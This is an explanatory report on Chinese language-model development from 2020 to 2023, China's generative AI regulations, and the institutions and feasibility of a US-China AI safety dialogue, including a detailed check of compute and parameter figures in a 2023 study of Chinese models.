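# Chinese AI Development and the Feasibility of a US-China AI Safety Dialogue

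## What a US-China AI safety dialogue would be, and who would take part

A US-China AI safety dialogue is a regular exchange between the two countries about how to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. American and Chinese developers build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and their governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military advantage. The case for talking rests on a narrower shared interest, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a biological weapon endangers both countries, regardless of which one built it. Officials from both governments first met on the subject in 2024, and in September 2026 their leaders agreed on a standing dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains that Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue" and Washington calls it the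 "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The idea of a US-China AI safety dialogue drew wide attention in 2023, when China kept coming up in American debates over AI regulation. Opponents of new rules warned that they would slow American development and let China overtake the United States. Whether they were right depended on how good Chinese models were, whether the Chinese government would restrain them, and whether the two countries could talk about the dangers.

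### The technology in brief

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained to predict text. Its developers give it an enormous body of writing, split into short pieces called tokens, and have it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of stored numbers, to make the correct tokens more probable. After training on hundreds of billions of tokens, the model can write prose and computer code and answer questions. With further training it can also carry out tasks on a computer by itself, and developers then call it an agent. Generative AI is the broader category, which also includes systems that produce images, audio and video.

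Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in this process. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Training on that scale requires thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can design such chips and fewer can manufacture them, so compute is the ingredient of AI that one government can most easily deny another. American export controls on chips rely on this.

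A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at the time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download and run. Neither the developer nor its government can recall the copies, and a user with modest resources can retrain one to remove its safeguards. Chinese developers have released many of their models in this form. This matters for any agreement because a rule that Beijing applies to chatbots inside China does not affect copies already running elsewhere.

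### One Chinese word for safety and security

Both governments say they want safe AI, but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" for the title of *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of a Chinese standard for generative AI. A note in the translation defines "safety" as preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and "security" as preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. The standard's original Chinese-produced English version used "security".

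The choice between "safe" and "secure" can change what a policy means. For years, senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party have used a phrase that *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates as "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". If the word is read as "safe", the phrase means that AI systems should not malfunction or escape their operators' control. If it is read as "secure", the phrase means that China should hold the technology itself so that no rival can cut it off, and "controllable" then refers to control by the state rather than the operator. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, judged from the context that the leaders had mostly meant "secure", so an American negotiator who took the phrase as a promise about technical safety would have misread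 it.

Much of what Chinese regulators have done under the name of *anquan* is content control, or keeping a model from producing text that the Party considers politically harmful. This is not quite "safety" or "security" in CSET's sense. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media and censorship, examined the series of standards to which CSET's text belongs. Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and refresh them every month. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. The group also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two answered only with statements praising the government's work for ethnic minorities.

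Product safety concerns the ordinary harms that a service can do to its users and to third parties, such as leaked personal information, biased decisions or copyright infringement. Chinese standards cover these as well, and CSET notes that regulators elsewhere recognise many of the same problems. Severe risks are dangers on another scale: loss of human control over an AI system, a major cyberattack, help with biological weapons. They cross borders, and they are the natural subject of talks between rivals. Xi Jinping has spoken of at least one of them himself. In a speech of 2026 he called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements by an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI. (The institute was looking for encouraging quotations, so its selection is no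 guide to how often Chinese leaders talk this way.)

Since about 2023, some official Chinese uses of *anquan* have come closer to this last meaning, as Sheehan told the China Media Project in the interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024). The older meanings are still in use, and only context shows which one applies in a given document.

### Who holds power in China

In China the Party outranks the state. The Party's Politburo, a body of 24 top officials under Xi, sets political direction, and Party commissions and committees carry it into the ministries. The detailed rules come from lower-ranking bodies. Ministries and two agencies somewhat more powerful than ministries have issued almost all of China's AI regulations, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026.

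One of those agencies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and AI. It led the drafting of the Interim Measures, the binding 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public. A company must file its model with the CAC before launching such a service. The CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission whose chairman, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, writes the technical tests. Its main standard for generative AI is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to get its model through the CAC's filing process.

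The other agency is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries, although Sheehan cautions that nobody announced this role and outsiders cannot tell how well it works. The Ministry of Science and Technology led China's first national AI plan in 2017 and now mainly advises the leadership and funds research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts the diplomacy, and its arms control department coordinates AI matters, but the ministry does not regulate the companies that build the models.

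Those companies include large technology firms (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance, the developer of TikTok) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. State-backed laboratories, notably the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do safety research and bring Chinese and foreign scientists together. None of these companies or laboratories can make commitments on the government's behalf, but they can influence policy. Chinese scholars and companies, including Baidu, pressed the CAC to soften its first draft of the generative AI rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the final text reflected many of the experts' suggestions.

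### Who holds power in the United States

An American president can open talks and direct federal agencies, but has much less authority over how a private laboratory trains a model. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI by October 2026, though California and some other states had adopted narrower measures. The leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore work largely under their own safety policies. In September 2026, several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal and outside reviews of their work. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court enforces it.

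Several offices in the administration share responsibility for the subject. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), and has been the main American voice on the dialogue with China. The State Department handles the wider diplomacy, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio worked with China's foreign minister to prepare the November 2026 summit.

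The Commerce Department has real leverage because it writes and enforces the export controls on advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the department tightened them again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, with new restrictions covering overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Treasury and State helped to draft the new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The officials who talk to Beijing about shared dangers therefore also help to restrict its supply of chips, and a Chinese negotiator is unlikely to treat the two subjects as separate.

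Even without passing a law, members of Congress can complicate a president's China policy through hearings, investigations and oversight, as Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can sign a lesser agreement alone, but a successor can usually drop it just as easily.

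Neither government can give orders to the other's developers, so each would have to bind its own companies to any restraint the two agreed on. China already requires public AI services to pass a government review, although officials designed it to control content. Sheehan reports that the CAC and the bodies under it have also begun to look at AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. The US government has strong legal powers over what American companies sell to China, but much weaker powers over what they build at home.

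This affects who should take part. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation in 2024, which also included the science and industry ministries, the NDRC, the CAC and the Party's foreign affairs commission. As far as Sheehan could establish, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce departments. For the new dialogue, he proposes He Lifeng, the vice premier who already negotiates with Bessent on trade, as the natural top-level counterpart, and the CAC for any working group on testing models. He repeatedly notes in his guide that the Chinese officials who are used to dealing with Americans often lack power at home, while the powerful ones are often inexperienced with foreigners or unwilling to deal with them. The CAC is the clearest example, because it is a domestic, ideological body but would have to carry out most of what a testing agreement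 required.

### Official talks and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats call a meeting of governments "track 1". Participants can make commitments on behalf of a state only in track 1 meetings. "Track 2" is unofficial dialogue among scholars, company staff and former officials, and "track 1.5" mixes the two, usually with serving officials who attend in a private capacity.

The best-known unofficial series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they and the head of Zhipu AI signed a statement on red lines that AI development should not cross. The statement did not bind any government, but such meetings may matter more in China than an American would expect because, as Sheehan points out, Chinese academics fill the government's advisory bodies and often have more influence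 on policy than their American peers. The meetings also let participants try out ideas before officials risk their reputations on them.

### Four levels of feasibility

People who disagree about whether a dialogue is feasible often want it to achieve different things. There are four levels of achievement: a meeting, an agreed text, a working communication channel and verifiable limits. Nuclear arms control offers an example of each.

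Both sides can attend a meeting without committing to anything further. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met as a group for the first time and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

An agreed text commits both sides to the same words. At Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration did not eliminate any missiles, but officials on both sides could cite it as a premise in later negotiations.

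To work, a channel needs equipment, staff to receive messages, and rules that hold up in a crisis, not just an announcement. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link in June 1963 and had it running by the end of August.

In a checkable restraint, each side gives something up and lets the other verify it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each sent inspectors to the other's sites. Inspectors can count missiles, but limits on AI models would be harder to verify because a model's weights are a computer file that anyone who holds it can copy.

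Some useful cooperation does not fit on this scale. Sheehan recalls that the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, because a safer Soviet arsenal was in America's interest too. No equivalent technology existed for AI when he wrote in 2024. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan expects the most important measures to be domestic, with some exchange of testing methods between the two countries and little bargaining of one restraint against another. This would require much less diplomacy than a treaty. But each government would largely have to trust the other's safeguards, and the pressure to cut corners is greatest when a rival may be doing the same.

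### Why the question became urgent

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an LLM, on 30 November 2022. It shocked China, whose developers had plainly fallen behind despite years of investment and official confidence. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China the month before, and the Chinese economy was in serious trouble, so the country's leaders had strong reasons to put catching up ahead of controlling AI. But ChatGPT also made warnings about much more powerful systems easier to believe, in China as well as in the West. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence devoted a full day of its conference to the safety of frontier models, with prominent Chinese and Western scientists on the programme. By then American lawmakers were considering their own rules, and their main question about China was how far behind it really was.

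## Chinese language models from 2020 to 2023

In April 2023, the political scientists Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Jenny Xiao of Columbia published *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, the most detailed assessment in English of how far behind China was. The paper examined 26 large Chinese models that had appeared between 2020 and 2022. All of those models are now obsolete, and comparing them with the American systems of the time does not show where China stands in 2026. But the American debate of 2023 centered on such comparisons, and several of the numbers behind them were wrong or measured the wrong thing.

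### The 26 models

Ding and Xiao aimed to cover the most significant language and multimodal models (the latter handle images, video or sound as well as text). They judged significance by parameter count and training compute. For each model they recorded the developers, funding, data, hardware, test results and any discussion of ethics or conditions of access. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, including some who had worked on the models, and followed discussion on WeChat, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and in the press.

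The 26 models in the sample are a rather odd mix, which affects how any percentage based on them should be read. The earliest is CPM, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The largest, BaGuaLu, has 14.5 trillion parameters. The sample also includes ConSERT, which its developers trained on a single chip in a few minutes, and several image generators, one of them partly Canadian.

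Ding and Xiao concluded from test scores and model size that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the Western state of the art. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. The developers of the image generators CogView and ERNIE-ViLG reported better results than OpenAI's DALL-E, using machine-translated captions to make the comparison possible. But many other teams trained and tested their models only in Chinese, so their results could not be compared directly with those of American models.

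Most of these results came from the developers themselves, and their papers need close reading. The largest version of Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters, but *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reports results on the standard set of language tasks only for the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion. For the largest version, it reports how well the model predicted unseen text and gives samples of its poems, summaries and fiction. Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, then presented its own 245-billion-parameter model as better than PanGu-α. However, the PanGu-α scores that *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives for a Chinese reading-comprehension test match the ones Huawei had published for its 13-billion version, so on that test Inspur had beaten a model about a nineteenth of the size of its own.

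Yuan 1.0 wrote fluently. Inspur picked 24 of its texts, from couplets to news stories, and asked people to tell them from human writing. The 83 who returned valid questionnaires were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But the test measured style more than knowledge, and Wu and colleagues noticed that the model began to repeat itself in articles longer than 1,000 characters.

Chinese developers also had to build their own training data. The Huawei team (Zeng and colleagues) knew of no Chinese text collection much above 300 gigabytes, so they gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw material and kept 1.1 terabytes. Inspur filtered about 850 terabytes down to five. Both teams removed "sensitive" material. Huawei dropped any web document that contained more than three words from a list of 724, while Inspur used a list of 9,759 words. Some Chinese developers were therefore already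 filtering training data in 2021, two years before the Interim Measures and before any regulation of generative AI required it.

### Why parameter counts misled

The press preferred model size as evidence of Chinese progress. In the summer of 2021, BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained and treated it as a symbol of that progress.

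Ding and Xiao found that WuDao 2.0 was a series of models, not the single model described in media coverage. The series included a language model (CPM-2), a model for images and text, the image generator CogView, and M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter system, so outsiders could not assess it. The published scores were also hard to compare with GPT-3's, because BAAI may have worded its prompts differently, and wording affects results.

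The huge parameter counts also had a technical cause. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts, the design that Wu and colleagues attribute to WuDao and M6, divides many of its parameters into blocks and uses only a few blocks for each token, so developers can add parameters with little extra computation per token. Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, had ten trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3. Alibaba trained it in ten days on 512 Nvidia V100 chips. At the chips' theoretical top speed, that is at most about 5.5 × 10²² operations, less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

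Dense models could mislead as well, as the usual estimate of training compute (six times parameters times tokens) makes plain:

- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP
- PanGu-α: 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²² FLOP

PanGu-α was 18 per cent larger than GPT-3 but had about a sixth of the training. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that it was "still under-trained", since its prediction error was still falling when they stopped. (The figure of 40 billion tokens is Ding and Xiao's. Inspur's estimate of PanGu-α's compute implies nearly the same number, but the schedule in Huawei's own paper multiplies out to about 409 billion, which would put the model above GPT-3. Ding and Xiao write that Huawei cut the training short, and that may explain the difference.)

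In 2022 the London laboratory DeepMind published Chinchilla, a model whose results suggested that more training data could matter as much as more parameters. Developers then competed less to build ever larger models. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (October 2023) lists token counts for several later Chinese models, which show how far developers had moved towards using more data. It reports that the start-up Baichuan trained its Baichuan 2 models on 2.6 trillion tokens. The larger of them had about a sixteenth of PanGu-α's parameters but used four times its training compute.

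| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the rule of six (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 100% |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 207 billion | 40 billion | 0.50 × 10²³ | 16% |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.65 × 10²³ | 84% |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | over 400 billion | 3.12 × 10²³ | 99% |
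| Baichuan 2 (larger version) | 2023 | 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2.03 × 10²³ | 64% |

### Had anyone matched GPT-3?

Ding and Xiao also compared training compute directly. They reported that some Chinese models had matched or passed GPT-3, but neither of their two examples supports this claim.

Wu and colleagues claimed that training Inspur's Yuan 1.0 took 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) But Inspur calculated its figure by multiplying parameters by tokens by eight, while GPT-3's figure corresponds to a factor of six. The higher factor counts the recalculation of intermediate results that Inspur's engineers had discarded to save memory. The chips did perform those extra operations, but the model learned nothing more from them. With a factor of six, Yuan 1.0's training compute was about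 16 per cent below GPT-3's.

The other example was Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters. The study gives two conflicting figures for Titan's training compute: 4.2 × 10²² FLOP in the table, and 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, in the text, which is more than seven times as much. The larger figure comes from a passage in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) about how demanding such training is. They estimated that a model like GPT-3 would take 28 days to train on 2,048 Nvidia V100 chips. Ding and Xiao read this as the time for Titan, so the figure that seemed to show Baidu matching GPT-3 was an estimate for GPT-3 itself. Titan was still in training when Baidu tested it and wrote the paper.

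Other rows in the study's table also need checking before reuse. The table lists 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for ERNIE 3.0, but training a 10-billion-parameter model on 375 billion tokens takes nearly ten thousand times that. It lists 4.6 × 10²² FLOP for GLM-130B, which Tsinghua, BAAI and the start-up Zhipu AI released in August 2022, but training that model on 400 billion tokens would take about 3.1 × 10²³. If the token count is right, GLM-130B is the first model in the study with good evidence that its training compute reached GPT-3's level.

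Ding and Xiao have better evidence for their claim that some developers ran short of compute. Alibaba had planned to train PLUG, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on 128 Nvidia A100 chips for 120 days, but cut the run to 35 days. Ding and Xiao cite both PLUG and PanGu-α as evidence that limited compute had held back performance.

### Dependence on Nvidia

Most Chinese developers trained their models on chips from the American company Nvidia, usually the V100 or its successor, the A100. In Ding and Xiao's table of 26 models, 16 entries list Nvidia hardware, and only three models had developers who explicitly reported not using it. The other seven entries do not identify the chips, so the number of exceptions could be somewhat higher.

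The study's text lists the three exceptions as PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and BaGuaLu, but Baidu trained Titan on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910 processors. Going by the table, the third exception is Zidong Taichu rather than Titan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences trained Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and sound, on Ascend hardware.

Chinese developers could train large language models on Chinese chips, but this took extra engineering. Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend processors, using its own software. Researchers from Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab trained BaGuaLu on a new Chinese supercomputer of the Sunway series, whose 14-nanometre processors Ding and Xiao call "rather dated". Their table gives the model's size as 14.5 trillion parameters; the 174 trillion they cite elsewhere is the size the system could handle. Sun and colleagues found Ascend chips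 slow at the small, irregular calculations common in language processing. They redistributed the work across the cluster and added 22 per cent more chips, which more than doubled throughput. Most of the gain came from the redistribution, so a developer who only swapped Nvidia chips for Ascend ones could have wasted much of the hardware.

The American chip controls of October 2022 turned this dependence into a strategic problem.

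### The state-backed laboratories

The Chinese government was more involved in language model research than Western governments were. It traditionally funded research through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. For large models, it also worked through laboratories that pooled public money, computing power, university researchers and company engineers. Ding and Xiao think this "big science" approach may suit projects that need so much compute.

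BAAI was the most prominent. It is sponsored by the science ministry and the Beijing city authorities, and since its founding in November 2018 it has drawn scholars from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and senior people from Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. Ding and Xiao describe it as apparently China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In April 2022 readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in a 200-page BAAI literature review with nearly a hundred authors. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had passed the writing to graduate students, some of whom had as little as a week to write a whole section.

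Two laboratories illustrate the lack of a simple line between government and industry in Chinese AI. The Zhejiang provincial government set up Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou with Zhejiang University and Alibaba in September 2017, and the lab took part in BaGuaLu. Peng Cheng Lab opened in Shenzhen in March 2018, after a series of talks by Xi Jinping on the importance of technology to the region. It collaborated on PanGu-α and supplied Ascend chips for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which let Baidu, a private company, train on domestic hardware that it did not have in its own data centres.

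### National pride

About half of the projects discussed ethics or governance, but Ding and Xiao also found a good deal of what they call technonationalism, treating technical achievements as a measure of national strength. Some of it was marketing, as when Huawei advertised PanGu-α as a product of a wholly domestic hardware and software ecosystem. In describing Titan, Baidu stressed its own PaddlePaddle software and Huawei's processors, though it had also used Nvidia's.

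Chinese developers built large language models partly out of anxiety about being denied access to foreign ones. OpenAI did not offer its interface to GPT-3 in China, and a BAAI expert warned in an official video that such restrictions could amount to a "technological blockade" if language models became a strategic resource. He compared the development of large models to an arms race and said that BAAI had a duty to release its own. At BAAI's 2021 conference, the developers of WuDao 2.0 claimed that it had set records on nine international tests and compared it point by point with systems from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

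Statements like these are weak evidence of what China's leadership wanted, because they came mostly from laboratories and companies trying to win funding and sell products. They were nonetheless easy to quote in Washington as proof that China was racing.

### The rush of 2023

ChatGPT shifted competition among Chinese language model developers from research to commercial products. Baidu presented its rival chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen in April and later released smaller open versions under the name Qwen. In June, BAAI published Aquila with 7 billion parameters, compared with the 1.75 trillion it had advertised for WuDao 2.0 two years earlier. Tencent introduced industry-specific models the same month, and the online retailer JD did so in July.

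Start-ups also began developing models. Kai-Fu Lee, a well-known investor and AI expert, announced a venture in March and hired staff who had worked at Alibaba, Baidu, Microsoft and Google. The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*, a survey that drew on discussions with the leading firms, reported that by September his company was testing its first model and planned versions with 30 and 70 billion parameters. There was also public funding, some of it from local governments.

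Cheng (2023) reported in *Catching up, eyeing edge in chatbot niches*, an article for the state-run newspaper China Daily, that the Internet Society of China had counted more than 80 large language models by late August. An institute under the science ministry separately reported that 38 models came from Beijing and 20 from Guangdong. In September, The China Project put the number of developers at close to 100, and a Tencent vice-president declared that a "war of a hundred models" had begun.

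Like parameter counts, these totals were a poor guide to Chinese capability. Many of the models served a single industry. Tencent's head of cloud services, Dowson Tong, told Cheng that businesses did not want general chatbots, which learn errors and rumours from public text and could expose a company to legal claims. Models for business customers also faced fewer content rules, because the public could not use them. *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, explains that many developers relied on open models from abroad, above all Llama, from the American company Meta. A company that adapted Llama could offer a respectable product within months without showing that it could train such a model itself.

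The first eight approved models, led by Ernie Bot, became available to the public in August. About a dozen companies had permission by early September, and the list had grown to 117 by the time MERICS wrote. MERICS blames heavy regulation for the late start. By contrast, The China Project's impression in September was that companies were pressing ahead without much concern, and that the regulator had approved the first services within weeks of the new rules taking effect. These accounts can both be right, because the approval process delayed the public launch but there is little sign that it slowed the building of models. Baidu had a chatbot to show in March and could not open it to everyone until August.

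### Test scores and the size of the gap

Some Chinese companies soon claimed to have caught up. By some estimates, Ernie Bot 3.5, which Baidu released that summer, outperformed GPT-4 on several measures. Tencent claimed that its Hunyuan model was more capable than ChatGPT, then best known for running on GPT-3.5, and that it made up facts 30 per cent less often than Meta's Llama 2. In August the Xinhua Research Institute compared several Chinese models and ranked Spark, from the speech-technology company iFlytek, above Ernie Bot.

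These tests probably measured different things, since their results at face value would have placed at least two Chinese chatbots above GPT-4 less than six months after its release. The China Project cautioned that outsiders could hardly verify Baidu's results without API access to run their own tests, and it found Tencent's claims just as difficult to check. Its own survey overstates one such claim, crediting BAAI's Wen Hui 1.0 with beating GPT-3.5. BAAI released Wen Hui in March 2021, before GPT-3.5 existed, and the comparison in Ding and Xiao's table is with "GPT", apparently an older and much weaker model.

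MERICS later judged many Chinese models competitive on global leaderboards and especially strong in Chinese. A Chinese chatbot could therefore be the better choice for a customer in Shanghai even if it trailed GPT-4 on English questions or programming.

Ding and Xiao gave no figure in months or years for the gap between Chinese and American models, and the dates support several. By parameters, China passed GPT-3 with PanGu-α in April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI's announcement. By training compute, it took 26 months, until August 2022, if GLM-130B is the right milestone. By then American developers had moved on to larger training runs, so a model at GPT-3's level was no longer at the frontier. Chinese companies opened their first approved chatbots to the public about nine months after ChatGPT's release, but that interval compares launch dates and is weak evidence about quality.

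The compute figure is the most informative of these because it is the hardest to inflate and the closest to what limited Chinese developers. It suggests that China's first training run on GPT-3's scale came in 2022, roughly two years after the first in the United States. It cannot be used to determine how far the Chinese models of 2023 were behind GPT-4, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

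Forecasts at the time depended on access to chips. The largest Chinese companies had stockpiled Nvidia hardware and ordered about $5 billion more, mostly versions that Nvidia had modified to comply with American export controls. The China Project therefore expected the controls to have little effect at first. It thought their effectiveness would be tested two or three years later, when Western hardware had advanced and Chinese companies could not buy it.

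## China's rules for generative AI, 2023 to 2026

China was already regulating AI when ChatGPT appeared. Rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what posts or videos an app shows next, took effect on 1 March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for synthetic media such as deepfakes, followed on 10 January 2023. The first set required companies to file their algorithms with the government, and the second required labels on generated content and identity checks on users, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client briefing from the American law firm Latham & Watkins. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, says China tends to build each new regulation from the tools of the last one, and the 2023 chatbot rules fit that pattern.

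### From the draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It approved a revised text internally on 23 May, issued it jointly with six other agencies on 10 July and published it on 13 July. The measures took effect on 15 August. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the draft with the final text. Most of the provisions that would have cost companies money had changed.

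| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public in mainland China, with an exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public (Art. 2) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
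| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers must work to make content more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers answer for the legality of their sources and ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers take "effective measures" to improve those qualities (Art. 7) |
| Identity checks | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | Providers sign a service agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
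| Correction of faults | Filtering, plus retraining within three months so that the fault does not recur (Art. 15) | Providers stop, remove and report illegal content, with no three-month deadline (Art. 14) |
| Penalties | Suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Suspension, and no fine under the Measures themselves (Art. 21) |
| Development | One article of general support (Art. 3) | Three articles on innovation, shared computing power and public training data (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |

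Some of the draft's demands were technically impossible. A language model only predicts probable text, so no developer could promise that everything it wrote would be true. Developers also couldn't vouch for the accuracy of hundreds of billions of training tokens, most of them from the internet. They couldn't fully meet the three-month rule either, because retraining makes a bad answer less likely but doesn't rule it out. Sun and Zeng describe the change from the draft to the final text as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. Under the final text, a provider that makes a serious effort can comply even if its chatbot still gets things wrong.

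The exemption in Article 2 also clarified how the rules apply to research. The draft's Chinese wording could mean that they covered research itself, as Huang and colleagues translate it, or only research that led to a public service. The final text excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's own WeChat account that supports one such organisation supplying models to another. The exemption makes commercial sense, but it leaves a large gap in addressing severe risks, because a company can train a very capable model and use it internally for months without any duty under the Measures to assess it.

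The rules cover foreign services that people in China can reach. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but ChatGPT logins were sold on the shopping site Taobao shortly after the chatbot's release. Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking them.

Two of the concessions were minor. The Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023) confirms that the duty to collect users' real identities was dropped from the text, but the deep synthesis rules still require identity checks. The CAC also gave up a fine of at most about $14,000, which would have been negligible for a large company, but kept the more damaging power to suspend a service.

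Under Article 19, a provider being inspected must explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and must supply technical and data support. Sun and Zeng consider the article narrower in subject than its equivalent in the draft but stricter in substance, because inspectors can ask for the data and algorithms, not only descriptions of them. Officials must protect what they learn. The article therefore gives Chinese regulators a legal way to obtain a company's records, but it does not provide for sharing the findings with a foreign government.

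### Who bargained, and over what

The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final text. The new signatories included the NDRC and the ministries for science and industry, which have a mandate to promote the technology, and Sun and Zeng expect these bodies to handle the new articles on development. Sun and Zeng also link several changes to comments from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and other companies, and from research institutes attached to government bodies such as the industry ministry. Their evidence is that the changes match the comments, which suggests influence but cannot show who persuaded whom.

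The CAC approved its revised text only 13 days after the comment period closed, and almost seven weeks then passed before the joint release. This timing suggests that either the CAC had expected to give up parts of its draft, or the other agencies made changes in May and June. Both would be ordinary bargaining, and the second would mean the CAC did not have final say over its own regulation.

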